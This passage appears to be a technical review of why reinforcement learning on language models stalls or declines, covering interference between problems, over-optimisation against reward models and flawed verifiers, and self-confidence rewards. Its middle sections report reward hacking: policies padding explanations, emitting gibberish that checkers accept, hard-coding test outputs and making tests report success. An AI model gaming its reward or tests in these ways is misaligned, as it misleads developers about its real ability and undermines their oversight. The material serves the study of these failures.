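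If the grader mistakenly rejects one right answer out of 16 and accepts the rest, the update lowers that answer's probability as much as if it were wrong.

Rewards for something other than correctness can also determine the whole update once the policy stops making mistakes, even if they hardly mattered before. Suppose four right answers earn small brevity bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. GRPO's scaling turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Bonuses a hundred times larger would give the same advantages.

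Numerical errors can distort an update, for example when the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. The advantage multiplies these errors, so they have no effect in a group where every advantage is zero. They can affect the update only through groups with mixed rewards, most of which come from other problems.

Finally, even an accurate update for one problem can change the model's answers to others, because the same parameters produce all of them. This source of drift has been measured most directly.

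### Negative interference

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* gives a formula for the effect. After one small update on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · K,

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. K is the dot product of two gradients, one for each answer, and each gradient lists how the log-probability of its answer responds to every parameter. If K is positive, rewarding y also makes y′ more likely. If K is negative, it makes y′ less likely, which the paper calls negative interference when y′ is correct.

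For example, in a network with two parameters and gradients (1, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0.2), K is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. With an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the log-probability of y′ by 0.03, so its probability falls by about 3%.

Computing K for a large model takes too much compute, so the researchers measured its effects instead. Before training, the base model wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then tracked the policy's probabilities for these answers during training. The correct answers became steadily less likely, and single updates had a growing effect on answers outside the training batch. Pass@1, averaged over four tests, kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's level after about 300 steps and continued to fall. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was correlated with larger losses in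 pass@128.

The probability of a particular text is an imperfect measure of whether the policy can still solve a problem. If the policy changes only its style, all of the base model's answers become less likely, even if the policy solves the same problems in different words. The correlation with pass@128 suggests that the policy also loses some real ability, but it does not show that interference caused the loss.

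The paper's proposed remedy, SELF, provides a partial test. It trains only on problems that the policy fails when it gives its most likely answer. It also reverses the KL penalty to KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes very large if the policy assigns almost no probability to answers that the base model gave. On the Minerva mathematics test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%, while SELF raised it to 71.7%. Pass@1 was about the same under both methods, at 29.4% and 30.4%. Interference also weakened under SELF. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, the comparison does not show which one protected coverage.

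Minerva also provides an example of a habit spreading from one set of problems to another. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Language worked better on the training problems, and the policy gradually stopped using code. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate at the start. Losing it reduced the model's coverage, but overall pass@1, the usual score, still rose.

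### From drift to a falling score

When a policy is nearly optimal, drift can lower its score more than raise it. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 held-out problems every time and never solves the other 40. Changes in its answers to the 60 can only lower the score. If interference makes it fail 2% of attempts on each of them, the score drops by 1.2 points, which is more than it would gain by mastering one new problem. Late in a run, when new successes are rare, these losses could outweigh the gains and cause a slow decline.

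Researchers have found that updates on some problems change the answers to others, and that coverage falls as the base model's correct answers become less likely. Single-attempt scores can also fall on tasks that a run leaves out. After Qwen's mathematics training, its score on ToolUse, a test of calling software tools in a fixed format, fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. The grader marked one ToolUse answer wrong because the trained model made the correct call but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call. The training contained no such tasks, so these losses must have come from the mathematics updates. Interference is not always harmful, since the same training raised Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading test, from 11.8% to 53.6% and improved Gemma's ToolUse score.

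These comparisons are between the base model and the model at step 200, so they don't track a score as it rises to a peak and then falls. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports the closest thing to a measured decline among problems of the same kind. In that paper, models trained only on hard problems gradually forgot easier ones. The same forgetting may lower the score in an ordinary run with mixed problems, but that is an inference.

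The inference is more plausible for dropped problems and benchmark problems than for problems still in training, where later updates can correct a new failure. If interference is the cause, scores on the dropped and benchmark problems should fall first, while the reward on current training problems does not. If they all fell at the same time, that would point to a different cause.

### Whether coverage comes back

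Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that coverage shrinks early in training and grows later, so short and long runs lead to opposite conclusions. Their account depends on a rare answer receiving a higher reward than the common one.

Suppose a common method earns a reward of 0.8, a rare one earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.38. The average reward is 0.5. The logit equation from the section on entropy gives rates of change of 0.18, 0.01 and −0.19 for the three logits. Their probability-weighted average is 0.036. The rare method's logit rises more slowly than that, so its probability falls even though it earns the highest reward.

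When the probabilities reach 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the average reward is 0.799. The common method's reward is now barely above average, and the rare method's logit rises faster than the weighted average, at 0.0030 against 0.0010. So the rare method's probability starts to recover, but about 13 times more slowly than it fell at first. A run that stops after the score has flattened would end before the rare method regains the probability it lost.

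The account's weak point is its assumption that the rare answer earns a higher reward. Under right-or-wrong grading, all correct answers to a problem earn the same reward, and the common one keeps gaining probability relative to the rare one. Yao and colleagues reply that differences in the update's probability ratios give some correct answers more weight than others, but they don't explain why this would favour the rare ones. The account is more convincing if the competing options are methods that succeed at different rates. A method that works 80% of the time would then have an average reward of 0.8, and a more reliable method could eventually overtake it.

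In their language-model experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with GRPO-N, a variant that uses only the updates from below-average answers. Lowering the probability of those answers spreads it over the alternatives. Entropy fell under both methods, but it stayed low under GRPO and later rose above its starting level under GRPO-N. At the end of training, pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 46.7% for both the base model and GRPO, and 66.7% for GRPO-N. Because these are final values, the experiments do not directly test whether coverage shrinks and then recovers.

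*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* tracked coverage during training and found that it was still falling when the runs ended. Supporters of the two-stage account can answer that those runs were too short, and they cite much longer ones such as ProRL. But counts by Wu and colleagues for two versions of the ProRL model give that answer little support. Relative to the base model, the first version gained 36 solutions and lost 163, and the second gained 48 and lost 175, a net loss of 127 each.

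## Reward hacking, when the measured reward rises and the true score falls

Interference between problems can lower a score even when the grading is perfect, but grading errors can also lower it. If some wrong answers earn reward, the policy can learn to produce them more often. The reward is then only a proxy for what the developers want, and optimising it can make the true score rise and then fall.

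### The over-optimisation law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave this effect its standard formula. At the time, the reward for training language models to follow instructions usually came from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Having people grade the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Each smaller model then supplied the proxy reward for training a policy, while the gold model separately scored the policy's answers.

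The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. It fitted

R = d(α − β ln d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The slope of this curve is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the score is β times d.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. It returns to zero when ln d = α/β, which here means d = exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2. Whatever the constants, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d of the peak. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. The formula doesn't hold very close to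 the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers might be better on average in that data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Training then pushes the policy to write answers so long that the extra length stops helping or does harm. Gao and colleagues think errors of this type account for most of the β term. Random errors would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the gold score has three times the variance of the noise, each extra point of proxy still brings 0.75 points of gold on average.

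Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data for the reward model also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

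*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and arrived at a different form, in which performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. This formula gives a plateau instead of a fall. Once K is larger than log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit, and more data helps slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 41%.

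### The same shape with a right-or-wrong verifier

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose that on one problem the policy has a 0.2 probability of giving a correct answer, a 0.3 probability of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a 0.5 probability of giving a wrong answer that it rejects. Stepping through the logit equation from the section on entropy gives this path.

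| Stage of training | Verifier reward | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Peak of the true score | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Later | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Later still | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At first, both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the main change is a drift towards the more common of the two accepted answers, which earn equal reward. The true score halves while the reward rises by only 0.14. If the correct answer had been the more common of the two at the start, the drift would have been towards it instead.

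In a real network, problems share parameters, so a shortcut that passes on many problems can gain from all of them even if it is rare on each. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for the true score to fall. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and p′ and q′ their rates of change. The true score is p(1 − q), and it falls when

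p · q′ > (1 − q) · p′.

The left side is the loss from accepted answers getting worse, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more answers. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a one-point rise in acceptance adds 0.5 points to the share of correct answers, while a one-point rise in q subtracts 0.9 points. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model against a flawed verifier, and acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

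A reward model's score can keep rising, so training keeps changing the policy, whereas a verifier's reward stops at 1. Once a hack works every time, the policy learns nothing more from that problem, and the true score may settle at a low level instead of falling to zero. The experiments with verifiers described below plot scores against training steps instead of KL divergence, so they can confirm the shape of the over-optimisation curve but don't test its formula.

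### Answer checkers

Programs that compare a final answer with the known one rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. However, they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average because the answers were in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Developers can reduce these rejections by having a language model recheck each rejected answer, but the language model can be fooled.

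Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of checker. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems, and its grades agreed closely with those of human annotators. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second check, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grade, and the best average over six mathematics tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. They then fine-tuned this model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers that the program had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's grade, which fell steeply towards the end, and test accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol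 such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text.

A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability during training. The policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, and training reinforces whichever of them pass. A weakness doesn't always lead to hacking, though. The off-the-shelf checker wrongly accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of deliberate attacks, yet the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to do so, in which case a stronger one might.

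Egashira and colleagues examined why some verifier errors cause a plateau and others a collapse. In their arithmetic experiments, a verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" led the policy to begin with that word and then mostly reason correctly, while one that accepted any answer containing "python" led it to write code and make up the code's output. The result depends on whether the rewarded behaviour usually goes with right or wrong answers. They measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get under a perfect verifier. For example, if one of four rollouts is right and the trigger appears only in two of the wrong ones, the conditional advantage is −0.58. Triggers that were common at the start of training led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive.

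The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the training result. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse result because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wrongly rejecting right answers did less harm in these experiments. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by inserting repeated words. Huang and colleagues, however, found that the gap between the program alone and the program with a second opinion did not close with more training. These findings are compatible because a policy can learn to avoid a format that the verifier rejects, but the policy gets no signal from a problem if the verifier rejects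 every form of the right answer that it is likely to write.

### A checker with an exact standard of comparison

GPT-4o can make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task whose true score a computer can calculate exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. The true score combines precision (the share of named features that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant features that the model names). If three features are relevant and the model names those three plus five others, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, for a combined score of 0.55.

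They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact score and several flawed checkers. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. The table shows one run with each checker.

| What earned the reward | True score at the end | Features named, early → late | Updates with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 11 |
| Naming enough features to fix the decision | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 68 |
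| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
| Exact score, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 0 |

The checkers in the second and third rows never penalise extra features, so the policy padded its explanations. At the end of the run in the second row, that checker gave the held-out answers 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. Averaged over two runs, the true score fell by about 0.08 from its starting value and ended 0.22 below that of the runs trained on the exact score, so most of the gap was improvement that the two runs missed.

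Padding recurred when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and another base model, but the size of the damage changed. In ten further runs, the shortfall against exact training ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. The experiment is good evidence that a checker of this type leads to hacking, but it cannot be used to predict how large the shortfall will be in another setting.

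### Weak unit tests

Unit tests can accept wrong code because they cover only some of the possible inputs. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the tests for 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, accept an incorrect repair.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared RL on the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, with RL on a stricter set. During training on the original tests, it tracked how much reward went to false positives, meaning programs that passed those tests but failed the stricter ones. The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on problems marked as leaky beforehand than on clean problems. However, a check of every false positive in one part of the experiment found that only about half were wrong, which suggests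 that the stricter tests also rejected some acceptable programs. The base model already made the same errors, which fits the three-answer example above, where training selects an accepted error that is already there. These figures measure how much reward went to wrong code, not whether correct code became rarer, so they are weaker evidence that the true score falls than the results for answer checkers.

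Hacks can also be common without raising the reported score. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 answers that its competitive programming model gave after RL and found hacking patterns in 60, mostly hard-coded outputs for the examples in the problem. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Hacking therefore accounted for almost none of the 566 answers that passed.

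Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied hacking in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to make the tests report success without doing the task, and when it did, its scores for harmful and deceptive behaviour on separate tests rose sharply. The researchers had told the model about such hacks beforehand, so the timing is a poor guide to when a model would discover them in an ordinary run. The result still means that hacking can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks where hacking earns reward.

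### Model graders

For open-ended tasks such as medical questions, developers often use a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, under otherwise identical settings. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

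With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To find out what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how often all three panel members disagreed with the grader about criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected, medicine | New credits the panel rejected, science |
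|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent progress was not real by the panel's standard. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The grader's typical mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim the answer never stated.

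On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. This is the clearest case here of a score rising and then falling on an outside benchmark. Only the grader differed between the two runs, which is strong evidence that grading errors caused the fall.

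### Hacking that hides a plateau

Hacking can also make a policy look as if it is still improving after its true score has levelled off. Suppose a policy correctly solves 50% of a set of coding problems at every checkpoint, but the share it passes by cheating grows from 0 to 20%. The pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, and a sigmoid fitted to it would estimate the combined ceiling of real ability and hacking.

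Published measurements of finished models have the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not regard these figures as robust. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, a difference large enough to hide a plateau or make progress look rapid. Comparing two models requires counting cheating the same way for both, and even then, if one cheats more than the other, the choice of rule may change which ranks higher.

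### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a better verifier. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the second opinion from a small off-the-shelf model added 25.7% to the training time and raised the best score by 2.3 points. They also tried a checker that gives a verdict without reasoning first. Attacks almost never fooled it, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grade throughout training. Size alone gave less protection. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a large model specialised in mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the attacks on average, compared with 1.2% for the general model of the same size.

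A stronger grader costs more to run and cannot correct a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare overall quality without the rubric, and the judges rated the model from before RL above even the one trained with the strong grader. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a checker before training by giving it pairs of answers whose true scores are known and counting how often it rates the worse one higher. The test takes little compute and needs no policy, but it requires answers with reliable scores. They also found that errors in the policy's favour did more harm than errors against it, so a strict checker is safer than a lenient one if developers have to choose.

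An accurate but expensive verifier can still help if developers use it only part of the time. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on one step in ten largely removed the plateaus, but they needed it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The policy often kept the trigger in its answers but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Moya and colleagues correct the update using audits, in which someone checks whether some of the accepted answers are right. In their language-model experiment, this reversed the decline in correctness. Checking takes labour, especially on the hard problems where developers most need it.

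Developers can collect new comparisons during training and use them to retrain a reward model. Under the over-optimisation law, dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds β d ln k to the final score. In the earlier example, two rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 3.0. Gao and colleagues derived this result assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test it.

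A KL penalty is easier to apply because it requires no new information about which answers are right, but this also limits what it can do. At the KL-regularised optimum, accepted answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the starting model. If 2% of the starting model's answers are correct and 1% are wrong but accepted, a third of the accepted answers remain wrong, and the true score can't exceed about 67% however strong the penalty is. If training reached that optimum, the penalty would at least stop the hacks from crowding out the correct answers. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. *SimHack* (2026) includes runs with different KL penalties on coding problems with known loopholes,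 which is the kind of comparison needed to test whether Gao and colleagues' result holds for verifiers.

Stopping early saves compute but gives up the further gains a better reward could produce. In the medical runs, stopping at step 200 would have kept the policy trained with the weak grader at 0.293, while training with the strong grader reached 0.316. Developers also can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. They can use the panel's score, but it takes three calls to frontier models for every criterion of every answer. To avoid those calls, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric the policy has absorbed. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the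 panel's score in all four of their runs, which is promising, but the runs all used a single family of models.

### Evidence that hacking caused a decline

To establish hacking, an independent grader has to score the same training answers that earned the reward. A falling benchmark score is not enough, because interference can lower it while the answers to the training problems remain correct. If hacking is the cause, the reward rises or stays high while the independent grade falls, whereas numerical instability that damages the policy will normally lower both. An unstable policy can also produce gibberish, so the important fact in Huang and colleagues' run was that the gibberish earned reward.

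Random grading errors can also lower the true score without any hacking. In Arunkumar and colleagues' run with a 15% error rate on each feature, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.678, about as much as it did with one of the hacked checkers. But the policy did not pad its explanations, and the faulty checker scored them lower than they deserved, whereas a hacked checker scores them higher than they deserve.

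The accepted errors should also be numerous enough to explain the fall in the true score. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, they grew from 39.0% of all answers to 97.2%, a rise of 58.2 points. The share of answers accepted rose by only 29.9 points, so the other 28.3 points replaced correct answers, exactly matching the fall in the true score. If a hack appears in 5% of answers while the true score drops by 20 points, something else must account for most of the drop.

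*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* shows how easily hacking and collapse can be confused. In this small experiment, Mukherjee trained a model to write 20-character summaries, with a penalty of one point for each character above or below that length. The model ended up filling its 256-token limit with random digits, one character per token, for a reward of −236. Switching to digits may have been a hack at first, because a digit adds fewer characters than a typical English token. But the reward then stalled far below its maximum of 0. Mukherjee attributes this to every answer having the same length, which reduced all the advantages to zero. The reward therefore stopped rising because the answers had lost their variety, even if the search for a higher reward had led to that loss.

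The strongest test of whether verifier errors caused a decline is to repair the verifier and change nothing else. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the decline and continue training twice, once with the old verifier and once with a better one. If only the run with the old verifier declines, that verifier's errors were the cause. The comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues come close to this, although their runs differ from the first step. The test still depends on a judgement of correctness from outside the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from prompts, answers, rewards and gradients alone whether accepted answers are wrong, because the record would be the same if they were all right. If the independent grader misses the same errors as the verifier, their scores will agree while the policy gets worse.

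## Training on the model's own confidence

Some research teams train without any outside grader, even a flawed verifier, because reference answers cost money and may not exist for the hardest problems. They compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, assuming that a model is more often right when it is confident or consistent. Scores usually rise at first, sometimes as fast as with reference answers, and then fall.

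### How confidence becomes a reward

The most common reward of this kind is majority agreement. Each rollout gets 1 if its final answer is the most frequent one in its group, and 0 otherwise. The other rewards use token probabilities. In the table, π_t is the policy's distribution over the next token at position t, y_t is the token drawn from it, T is the length of the answer, and U is the uniform distribution over tokens.

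| Reward | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | the distributions are far from even |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | entropy is low at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | the drawn tokens were likely on average |
| Probability | product of all π_t(y_t) | the answer as a whole was likely |

If the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and the token-level entropy reward is −0.33. If the probabilities are equal, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −0.69.

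A model can increase some of these rewards without becoming more confident in its answer. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, and ten have 0.35, so the probability reward favours short answers. The average log-probability is −0.105 in both cases, but adding 90 predictable tokens at 0.999 to the ten raises it to −0.011, so a reward based on the average favours padding. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on these rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The probability reward led to very short answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition.

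### The loop on two problems

Suppose eight rollouts on a problem give the answer 12 five times, 10 twice and 15 once, and 12 is right. If the reward is agreement with the majority, GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each other answer −1.29. A sound verifier would produce the same update. On another problem, five rollouts give 7, which is wrong, and three give 9, which is right. Each wrong answer now gets +0.77 and each right one −1.29, while a sound verifier would give the same values with opposite signs.

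Each update makes the favoured answer more common, so the next vote is more lopsided. He and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty of strength β, one full round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.625 rises to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. The pass rate rises to 0.97 on the problem where the majority answer is correct and falls from 0.375 to 0.03 on the other. The reward rises equally on both problems, but the average pass rate stays at 0.5.

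Accuracy improves only if right majorities outnumber wrong ones. If 80 of 100 problems resemble the one with the right majority, the average pass rate climbs from 0.575 to almost 0.80. In this simple case, the loop raises single-attempt accuracy almost to that of the starting majority vote, and accuracy then levels off without falling.

The KL penalty in the proof is relative to the previous round's policy, so it never stops the drift. A penalty relative to the original model would hold the favoured answer's probability at 0.82 in this example. The default runs had no KL penalty.

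### Early gains and later losses

*No Free Lunch* tested self-certainty and the two entropy rewards on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a weak KL penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 for training on self-certainty.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
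| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

The paper puts the turning point at about step 20, but this is only a rough summary. Under token-level entropy, Qwen3-4B improved until step 60, rising from 59.1% to 79.8%. Training of Qwen2.5-3B broke down by step 20 under trajectory-level entropy and by step 40 under token-level entropy.

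Two models were clearer exceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had extra mathematics training, mostly kept improving. The paper attributes this to the model's stronger knowledge of mathematics, but 80 steps may have been too few to show a decline. The instruction-tuned model lost accuracy from the start on both MATH-500 and GSM8K.

Much of the early gain came from better-presented answers rather than better reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B gave 260 right answers in the required format before training, 288 at step 20 and 261 at step 40. Including right answers in any other format, it gave 291, 289 and 261. By step 20, the model had learned to present its answers properly, partly by finishing before the length limit, but it solved no more problems. An instruction-tuned model already presents its answers properly, which would explain why it had nothing to gain.

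The paper attributes the later losses to overconfidence. As entropy falls, the policy uses words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" less often and reconsiders its reasoning less. The frequency of these words fell steadily in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.054 to 0.034. But in Qwen3-4B it stayed between 0.042 and 0.044 from step 20 onwards while accuracy dropped by five points, so the loss of these words can't be the whole explanation.

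### The sweeps and the Model Collapse Step

The tests by He and colleagues ran longer and added two rewards, majority agreement and probability, for a total of five. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority agreement matched or beat training with reference answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell and the assigned rewards agreed less with the true ones. Training deteriorated most slowly with majority agreement and self-certainty.

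They then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for the five rewards. Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts strongly affected when the decline came, but nearly every setting eventually led to one. Even a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They concluded that collapse is a fundamental limitation that engineering cannot remove.

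The timing of the collapse also depends on the model. Under majority agreement, reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while a version already trained on reasoning examples stayed above 80%. The Qwen and Llama base models both started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. This fits the finding in *No Free Lunch* that high-entropy models gain more from self-reward, because a model with poor formatting can gain a lot early and still collapse early.

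He and colleagues turned this difference into a measurement called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RL with reference answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven runs lasted 14 to 195 steps and used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary RL on the same models.

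This could be a way to choose a model for RL with little compute, although seven models are too few to tell whether the measure itself predicts the results or only reflects differences between model families. The claim that it needs no reference answers is also doubtful. Training needs none, but calculating reward accuracy does, because it compares the assigned rewards with the true ones.

### Separate problems or shared parameters

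The single-problem account can produce a fall as well as a plateau if problems sharpen at different speeds. In Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, each problem has two possible answers, and z is the log-odds of one of them. With three rollouts and majority agreement, the average update to z is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of that answer. Suppose the policy is right 70% of the time on half of its problems and 49% of the time on the rest. The 70% problems sharpen quickly, which raises the average score from 0.595 to about 0.67. The 49% problems start slowly because their votes are nearly tied, but they drift to the wrong answer in the end, and the score falls to 0.50.

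The proof by He and colleagues assumes that every problem keeps its starting majority answer. If so, the score can't settle below the share of problems on which that majority was right. But reward accuracy fell below 1% in the collapsing runs, which is far lower than this share for any model that starts with a reasonable number of right majorities, so many majorities must have changed. He and colleagues checked their assumption by training on one problem at a time, where no other problem could interfere.

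Their own experiments also point to an effect across problems. In runs of 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. Benchmark scores improved even when training used 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong.

Ding explains the dependence on the number of problems, N, by giving them a shared parameter v:

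zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, and λ sets how strongly v affects every problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preferred format, a bias towards short answers or a favourite number. With a learning rate of η, the average motion is

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

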